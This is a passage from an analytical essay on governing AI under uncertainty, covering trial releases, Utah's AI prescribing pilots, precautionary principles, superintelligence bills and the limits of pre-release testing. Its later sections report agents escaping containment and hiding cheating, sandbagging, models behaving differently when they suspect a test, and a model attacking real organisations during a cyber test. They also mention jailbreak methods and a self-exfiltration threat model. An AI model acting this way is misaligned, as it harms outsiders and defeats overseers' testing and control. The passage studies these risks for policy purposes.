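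| Decision | Value if first-year harm is 20 | Value if first-year harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere with no way back | 2 | −22 |
| Release everywhere, withdraw after a year if harmful | 8 | −16 |
| Try it in a tenth of the schools first | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Wait, and the facts emerge without use | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, and they do not | 1 | 0 |

The last figure is 0 because an authority that has learned nothing would do better not to release the chatbot. When the first-year harm is 100, waiting therefore beats the trial only if the chance of learning the facts elsewhere is more than about two in three.

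The example generously assumes that a year of use is certain to reveal the truth, that the authority will act on it, and that withdrawal costs nothing and stops the harm at once. It also ignores everything after the second year and treats one pupil's gain as cancelling another's loss.

Withdrawal is rarely free. If it costs *w*, the option to withdraw in the first version is worth 8 − 0.3*w*, which is less than the value of waiting for outside facts once *w* exceeds about 3.3. If *w* reaches 20, withdrawal costs as much as another year of harm, and the value drops to 2, the same as for a contract that can't be cancelled. Entrenchment reduces the option's value in this way even if the contract still includes the right to cancel.

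The probabilities are even more doubtful, since a truly ignorant authority has no reason to pick 0.7. If withdrawal is free, having the option to withdraw is never worse than lacking it, whatever the probability of harm. But the choice between releasing and waiting for outside facts does depend on that probability. In the first version, releasing is better than waiting only if the probability of harm is below one third. At 0.4, releasing with the option to withdraw is worth 4, while waiting is worth 6.

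### Running a release as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology into society amounts to an experiment, because some of its effects appear only once people use it. He therefore adapts conditions from the ethics of medical research.

Several of these conditions concern learning and containment. People should experiment only if there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. They should monitor the results, limit the hazards, scale up deliberately and avoid locking themselves in. They must be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should have good reason to expect a benefit, and should settle in advance who is responsible for what.

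Other conditions protect the people involved. Organisers should inform them, give them a say and let them withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Vulnerable people should get extra protection or be excluded. Hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversed or, if that isn't possible, compensated.

These conditions can conflict with the calculation. In the first version of the calculation, releasing the chatbot is worth 8 and waiting for facts from abroad is worth 7, so an authority that only adds up gains and losses would release it. Under Van de Poel's first condition, the authority would have to wait, because it can get the facts without exposing its own pupils.

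Utah has applied many of these ideas in medicine. A state agency can relax a rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months if the regulator of that field agrees, and can grant up to two extensions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its first prescribing pilot, with a term from October 2025 to October 2026, lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions that a physician has already written. At first, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. Later, the system may send renewals directly to the pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a physician. Reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary.

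Another company, Nolla Health, has permission to let its system diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe certain treatments for the skin. For pilots of this kind, the office describes three stages:

1. Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the fact. To reach this stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.
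3. Physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%, along with every reported injury or clinical disagreement.

The company must report any severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system goes back to full physician review. Oversight can therefore tighten as well as loosen. The office also says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

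The office has already changed the Doctronic pilot. Originally the system could advance after 250 renewals in total, so a rarely used group of drugs might have advanced after only a few reviews. Now each group needs 250 renewals of its own. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

Even 250 clean reviews can miss rare errors, just as a sample of chatbot conversations can. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 would be absent from 250 reviews about 78% of the time. Once reviewers check only a tenth of the renewals, such an error would appear in their sample on average once for every 10,000 renewals in total.

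The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires Doctronic to have a plan for "both identified and unknown risks". Patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI before the system handles their request. The company reports monthly on how often physicians agree with the system, and it must report any bad outcome it learns of. But a patient who falls ill and goes to a hospital may never tell the company, so the reports of bad outcomes could miss the most important cases.

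The office and the company can each end the agreement at any time, after which the ordinary rule applies again. This makes the decision easy to reverse while physicians still renew most prescriptions in the usual way, but reversing it would become harder if clinics cut the staff who do that work. Nobody can reverse the effects of a pill a patient has already taken, so Utah relies on compensation for any harm. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must insure themselves or set money aside.

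These documents describe how the pilots should work but don't report how patients have fared. Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about the supervision, and the office says it has met with the board to work through them. The European Union's AI Act also provides for supervised trials, which authorities can suspend or end if serious problems appear, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*.

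### Knowing about a risk and being able to act on it

Utah can loosen oversight in stages because every prescription must pass through licensed people. Many uses of generative AI have no such checkpoint. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) offers a way to compare such cases by separating what people know about a risk, such as its causes and severity, from their capacity to act on it, which depends on technical skill, legal authority and political support. Parson finds that knowledge and capacity both vary a good deal between technologies, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

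| Risk | What people know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution from new engines | Much, because the pollutants are familiar | Little at first, more as the harm becomes obvious |
| Accidents in aviation and nuclear power | Less, because serious accidents are rare and complex | Much, because there are few operators and many layers of protection |
| Early genetic engineering | Very little | Very much, because researchers were few and depended on public funds |
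| Smartphones' effects on teenagers | Little, because the effects depend on how people behave | Little, because use is spread over so many people |

Parson counts the first three as broadly successful, although he accepts that the genetic engineers may just have been lucky. Regulation of car exhaust came late but caught up, which was good enough only because the damage did not suddenly become irreversible. The aviation case best supports the view that control does not depend on foresight, because engineers could not predict every accident but could build in backups and learn from small failures.

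Parson puts AI among the hardest cases, in a group he calls weakly defined technologies. The term "AI" covers many activities with different risks, so a rule for AI as a whole can easily be too broad or too narrow. Utah avoids this problem by approving one product for a defined set of tasks.

His distinction also shows that one AI product can be easy to control in some respects and hard in others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. In this respect it resembles aviation, which has few operators. The developer cannot change downloaded copies or people's habits this way.

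Where people can't safely wait for knowledge, Parson recommends acting earlier and on weaker evidence, if necessary by restricting research. Because such controls will often be wrong, authorities must be able to tighten, loosen or redesign them as they learn. He would give more of this power to expert bodies, though he admits this raises questions about democratic legitimacy. Collingridge, who distrusted experts, would probably have been uneasy about that. Fast adjustment needs technical skill, but an expert body that outsiders can't challenge may be slow to admit its mistakes.

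### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Learning from use takes time, and the faster AI spreads, the less time there is. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that there is more time than the pace of new models suggests. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades.

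A new AI method affects society only after companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work. Each step limits how quickly the effects can arrive. Factories gained little from electric power for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

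Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, become cautious after failures like that of one predictive tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

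If harm comes mainly from use, then every step between the laboratory and daily life is an intervention point. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people rely too much on two extremes, a model trained to make safe decisions by itself and a person who approves everything it does. They point to methods in between:

- Audits and continuous monitoring can reveal problems before they spread.
- Strict limits on access give a system only the data and tools its task requires.
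- Automatic cut-offs stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. A sudden stock-market crash in 2010 led to new cut-offs of this kind for trading.
- Reversible actions let people keep meaningful control even when much of the work is automatic.

Organisations already know how to use most of these methods. The essay predicts that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work. On this account, control depends more on people and institutions than on the model's character, so it does not require a breakthrough in making models safe.

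Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model. They would therefore reject a calculation like the school authority's for such a risk. They advise policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing before a harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

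They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Governments should fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it will produce. By that standard, Utah's pilots have value even if they show that the state should keep its old rules.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the time scale, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting systems will make current estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin improving itself.

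The same reply distinguishes making a feature available from getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a new AI feature now reaches everyone at once, whereas early internet users had years to learn while prices fell and connections improved. They add that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and say they should have stressed resilience against such diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

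The argument for slow adoption is much stronger for organisations than for individuals. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can depend on a model, but a lonely person can start depending on a chatbot the evening they first try it. The figures on working hours and reasoning models are from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about how people use today's systems.

The journalist Derek Thompson praised the original essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He finds its economics more convincing than its view of danger. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. To counter misuse, they therefore rely on defences such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their software. They argue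 that restricting powerful models would gain only a few months because freely available ones soon catch up.

They also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires many agencies and industries to work together, whereas ordering a few AI companies to act is quick and easier to justify. This is a serious weakness in practice, because resilience offers no protection until someone builds it, and a few months' delay helps little if nobody uses the time to prepare.

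### Consent, scale and competition

Trials expose people to harm, including some who never agreed to take part. Doctronic's patients know they are dealing with AI and can ask for a human. A pupil whose school joins a trial has less choice, and her parents cannot consent to a specific harm that nobody has yet imagined. Volunteers in medical research face the same difficulty and deal with it by accepting that some risks are unknown.

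Public approval can partly replace individual consent, but a majority may then approve a trial whose harms fall on a minority. Defenders of trials can reply that an ordinary product launch also exposes people without their consent, usually with less monitoring. This is a good reason to prefer a trial to immediate wide release, but it does not justify a trial when people could learn the same thing without one.

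Other harms may not show up in a trial. Suppose the chatbot's first-year harm is 100 and the trial in a tenth of the schools sometimes fails to detect it. An authority that takes a clean result as proof of safety will then release a harmful chatbot everywhere in the second year. If *m* is the chance of missing the harm, the trial is worth 4.7 − 30*m*, so it is worse than never releasing the chatbot once *m* exceeds about 16%.

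A larger trial makes it easier to detect rare harms, but some harms depend on how many people use a product. A few schools that adopt the chatbot can still hire mathematics teachers if they give it up, but fewer people may train as teachers if every school adopts it, and a trial in a few schools would not reveal this. Increasing the scale in steps helps, provided that each step is a new trial and some schools stay outside for comparison. At the last step, no comparison group remains and schools depend on the chatbot most.

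Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay warns that learning from use has limits. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, even after billions of people have used it for years. Some effects of generative AI will resemble those of social media, and wide use alone will not make them clear.

Even without competition, a supplier may have reason to skip a careful trial. Suppose the chatbot's supplier receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of any harm. With the same figures as before, releasing everywhere is worth 11 to the supplier and a trial only 7.4, although wide release is worth −16 to society as a whole. The supplier would prefer the trial only if it bore more than about 23% of the harm. Competition, which this calculation leaves out, would strengthen the temptation to skip the trial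 because rivals would take customers while it was running.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such races are an old problem with known remedies. Meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Among self-driving car developers, the more cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, in large part because the authorities revoked Cruise's licence. A regulator can also remove the advantage of skipping a trial by requiring every company in its territory to run one, though rivals elsewhere can still release without one. Liability works less well when nobody can trace a harm to a particular product, and a short trial is likely to miss many of those harms too.

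## Holding back when harm could be irreversible

A trial helps only if people can recover from the harm it reveals. Some scientists and campaigners therefore argue that developers should not build or release an AI system if nobody could limit or undo its worst effects. They accept that people have less control over AI when they don't know its consequences, so they think people should wait until they know more. This idea comes from environmental and health policy, where regulators have often recognised a danger too late.

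### Weak and strong precaution

Regulators long disregarded the dangers of asbestos because scientists had not proved that it caused lung disease. By the time they had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites cases like this as one reason for precautionary principles, under which people guard against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real.

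Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, they must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public.

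In 2025, several AI developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models. This followed the weak principle, because they took precautions despite the uncertainty. The strong principle would have required them to show that the models were safe before releasing them.

Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never harm anyone, so a regulator that applied the strong principle to everything would stop even minor updates. The principle needs a limit on when it applies.

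### When to choose the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a limit in 2006. He started from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, but it is often too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

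Gardiner therefore drew on the political philosopher John Rawls and restricted maximin to cases that meet three conditions:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.

He also required the outcomes to be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this. Without this requirement, someone could always imagine a disaster that the precaution itself might cause.

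A routine chatbot update, such as one that makes replies shorter, meets none of the three conditions well. The developer has records of earlier updates and can try the new version on a few users first, so it can estimate how often most kinds of error will occur. Keeping the old version guarantees the minimum, but users may care a good deal about getting something better. The worst realistic outcome is a run of bad answers until the developer restores the old version. Some of those answers could permanently harm someone, but so can driving, and people don't apply maximin to every car journey. The developer should weigh the likely harms and benefits, unless the update also adds something like expert help with viruses.

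Suppose a company could build an autonomous system that outperforms people at most intellectual work, runs for months without supervision and designs its own successors. There is no record of similar systems from which to estimate the danger. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the literature on existential risk from AI, cites one paper that puts the chance of catastrophe as low as 0.05% if developers use a certain design, and another that argues AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Estimates this far apart are not reliable probabilities. Human extinction or permanent disempowerment would be unacceptable on almost any view.

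The condition about gains is harder to meet, because such a system might cure diseases. One interpretation is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would say this of extinction, but a patient who will die without a new treatment has reason to care a lot about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

Another rule, minimax regret, gives weight to the gains people miss. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative would have in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option with the smallest possible regret. With invented values, the two cases look like this:

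| Decision | If the technology works well | If it goes badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the chatbot update | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Keep the old version | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the autonomous system | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Do not build it | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Maximin favors keeping the old chatbot, while minimax regret favors releasing the update. Both favor holding back the autonomous system, so the case for restraint there holds even when its benefits are counted. But that case depends on the assumption, represented by the zeros in the last row, that holding back cannot itself end in disaster.

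*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single rule like Gardiner's captures what careful people do. It offers a few practices from navigation instead. A captain in fog, for example, can slow down and post a lookout without staying in port. Restraint in AI also comes in degrees, and current proposals differ considerably in what they would stop and for how long.

### What campaigners and legislators propose

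In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The campaign's examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Such a red line applies however capable the system is.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon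 among the signatories. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The proposal is strongly precautionary because developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe before they could build it.

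In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a draft treaty that would put a prohibition into practice. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI models. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models, but the halt might last for decades.

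In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to restrict advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Statement does, covering any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has merit. Gardiner's conditions can justify forbidding systems with unacceptable worst cases, but matching people at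 many tasks does not by itself make a system that dangerous.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, published a draft called the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines superintelligence as any system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. To stop developers before they reach that point, it also restricts improvements in certain skills, such as cyberattack and the manipulation of people, and forbids the automation of AI research. Developers could not defend themselves by saying they intended to produce benefits.

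More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In January the government had told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it were still debated, and that its AI Security Institute was helping to identify emerging risks (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government's approach is closer to weak precaution, because it responds to uncertainty by studying the risk but does not make developers prove safety first.

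### The costs of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution also harms people. A regulator that delays a medicine for fear of side effects leaves some patients ill, so a principle that forbids any serious risk would forbid both approving the medicine and delaying it.

This is a good argument against applying strong precaution everywhere. Gardiner's version can usually still give an answer, because it compares the worst cases on both sides. If delay would let many people die but the system could kill everyone, delay has the less bad worst case. The comparison is less clear if holding back could also be catastrophic, for example if only the forbidden system could stop a pandemic, but someone would have to show that this was realistic.

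Supporters of the Statement also want to keep AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, which would reduce the number of victims, though not to zero. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful abilities, impose costs on industry and give authoritarian governments some opportunities.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose waiting ten years would lose a tenth of the autonomous system's benefits, a loss of 100 in the table above. The wait is worthwhile on average if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one in 10,000. If people learn nothing in those ten years, the chance stays the same and the 100 is wasted.

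Some lessons come only from building and using a system, which is a serious problem for the Statement's temporary prohibition. If nobody may build anything close to superintelligence, scientists may never agree that it is safe, and the prohibition could become permanent. Defenders can reply that people can still learn plenty from existing systems. The sponsors of the American bill cite an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating. People could study that failure because they survived it. Lessons from today's agents may not apply to a far more capable system, but that is also a reason not to rely on learning from such a system's first serious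 failure.

The reply works better for a ban on the most capable systems than for a broad pause. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as large training runs, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power. They want these restrictions to be narrow, but some of the banned work might have helped people understand how to make AI safe.

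### If only some countries stop

A developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would favour a pause or a slowdown if others joined in, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

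Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that a lead in building superintelligence is not worth having, because the system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other and no country could wield it as a weapon. If every government believed this, none would have a reason to race. But a government that thinks its own engineers could control the system would still have a reason to, so the argument has to persuade rival governments as well as be correct.

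Inspection could make up for some of the missing trust. The most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few suppliers, so Scher and colleagues think a coalition could find existing chips and track new ones. They accept that this will become harder if algorithms improve or chips spread, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

International restraint has precedents. A speaker in the House of Lords pointed out that more than 98% of countries have ratified the treaty against chemical weapons (Westminster Brief). She also mentioned the 14-day limit on research with human embryos, which a British committee proposed long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Both limits were easier to accept than a cap on the computing power used to train AI would be, because they left most of chemistry and fertility treatment alone.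 The cap would also stop many models that would have turned out harmless.

### Judging a danger that does not exist yet

All these arguments assume that loss of control is a realistic danger. Bareis and colleagues doubt that the academic literature has shown this. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many defined dangerous AI by comparing it with humans, and a considerable proportion assumed that it would become conscious, sentient or autonomous without explaining how. Others calculated the probability or date of a catastrophe, which made speculation look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on.

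Bareis and colleagues conclude that these dangers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritize. They worry that such stories distract from present harms and from the power of the companies that tell them.

Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the papers is often fair, but their conclusion goes further than the evidence. A poor argument for a danger does not show that the danger is small. Their search left out books, blogs and unpublished reports, where much of this debate takes place, and they acknowledge that it did not capture every scientific view. The main argument that a system might resist correction also does not depend on the system being conscious, since the storage agent's reason to avoid being switched off comes from its goal.

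A better response to unstated assumptions is to state them, so that readers who reject one can see exactly where they disagree. A threat model sets out, step by step, how AI might lead to a catastrophe. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. He doesn't argue that these claims about an unknown future are plausible, but asks whether, if they hold, more ordinary harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks could make one another so much worse that together they end in catastrophe.

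Bales compares this to NASA's planning for space missions. Engineers look for failures plausible enough to investigate or prevent, without having to prove that any of them will happen. For AI, people can similarly divide a feared event into steps and look for evidence on each. Suppose the fear is that an autonomous agent copies itself to outside computers and its developer cannot remove it:

| Step | What people can study now | What might block it |
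|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to copy itself | Whether existing agents do so in tests, and why | Training that makes it accept shutdown |
| It breaks into outside computers | How well existing agents attack test networks | Strict limits on its network access |
| It finds enough chips to run on | How much computing power it needs, and who owns suitable chips | Checks by companies that rent out chips |
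| Nobody removes it in time | How quickly companies find and delete planted copies in a drill | Monitoring and agreed emergency procedures |

The row about chips gives the kind of material fact that Bareis and colleagues found missing. The step would be much less plausible if the model needed a rare cluster of thousands of chips than if it could run on an office computer. The rows about motives and skills are harder to judge because existing agents may be a poor guide to a more capable one.

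Multiplying guessed probabilities can make disaster seem less likely than it is. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 6%. But this covers only one route to disaster, and a system that failed at one might find another. A threat model also cannot include a mechanism that nobody has thought of. It can show that a danger is realistic enough to justify precaution, but the lack of a convincing model does not show that a new kind of system is safe.

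ControlAI's draft bill would make this kind of reasoning a legal duty. Before restricting the development of dangerous skills, a minister would have to publish the threat models behind the rules and explain how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk. The minister would also have to give reasons for thinking the rules are adequate and restrict no more than the threat models require. The minister would have to review the assessment at least every six months.

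## Can harms be foreseen before release?

A minister required to publish threat models would need to know what a new AI model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers and regulators learn most of this from tests before release. If these tests could reveal every serious harm, the third premise of the argument that ignorance weakens control would be false. That premise is that general-purpose AI limits people's understanding of its consequences.

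### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score a model. They let a developer compare a new model with older ones. Some measure dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack, and companies and governments rely partly on these when they decide about a release.

A good benchmark score can overstate how capable or safe a model is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. The model may also have seen the questions in training. Uuk and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

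Benchmarks are better evidence of danger than of safety. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, but a model that fails may have it too. The testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have performed below its real ability, which researchers call "sandbagging" and have seen in experiments. When developers added safeguards against weapons misuse in 2025, their tests had not settled whether their models could assist it.

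In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but the experts could still bypass every system they tested in some way. Red-teaming therefore gives an idea of how much effort an attack takes. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a criminal group, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can publish it for others to use.

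A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time, access or the right expertise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results depend on the team's members, instructions and number of attempts, and on which tools the model can use. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, which a red team might not think to try.

Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings instead of its answers, so they could in principle find a dangerous tendency that no test question had triggered. But they often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, because a model spreads information across billions of weights. Their methods also depend on large simplifications and can mislead people who use them carelessly. Uuk and colleagues add that even fully understanding how a model works might not be enough to foresee its harms,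 just as understanding how a virus works is not enough to predict how it will spread through a population. For now, interpretability is more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a model is treating a situation as a test.

### Why nobody can test every use

Suppose a developer lists 50 tasks, 40 languages, 20 kinds of user and 10 outside tools for its new model. That makes 400,000 combinations, before anyone varies the wording of a request. Testing only in English would not be enough, because safeguards sometimes fail in languages that were rare in the training data. A program could run all 400,000 conversations, but someone would have to judge the answers, and the list would still leave out tasks that users invent later.

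Testing can miss rare failures even in uses the developer has anticipated. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a developer would need to test about three million randomly chosen conversations and find no such harm. The leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users by the end of 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean at least 700 harmful conversations every week. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones, and nobody yet knows how people will use a new ability.

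Some harms take time to develop. A developer could pay volunteers to talk to an AI companion for a year before releasing it, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Such a test, like a trial in a few schools, would also miss effects that depend on how many people use the AI.

Testing works much better for a narrow product, such as a system that only chooses among approved letters, than for a general-purpose model. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for general-purpose AI. A developer that wants to rely on its tests therefore has to limit what people can use the model for.

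Regulators usually know less than developers, who may publish little about their data, their tests or the safety problems that arose during training. The data matter because researchers have shown that filtering them can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats. Outside scientists cannot easily repeat a developer's work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Developers may therefore be able to foresee some harms that surprise regulators. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to call for more disclosure, which could narrow this gap but would not fill the gaps in developers' own knowledge.

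### When a model suspects a test

AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested before release, which weakens the results because they may behave differently with real users. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

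Invented figures show how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 20% of the cases where it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the testers will see misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, it will misbehave in

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 18%

of those, about ten times as often as the tests suggested.

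It is not known whether real models differ this much. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is stricter than the British one, which counts cases where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without that information.

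A model can behave worse, as well as better, when it suspects a test. In a July 2026 cyber test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

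In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulated copies of the original set-up. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

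Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model describes everything as simulated in its reasoning. Otherwise testers could dismiss almost any bad result as play-acting. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones during a test could make the same mistake after release. Here the test exposed outsiders to harm, and the institute no longer routinely gives models internet access in its cyber tests.

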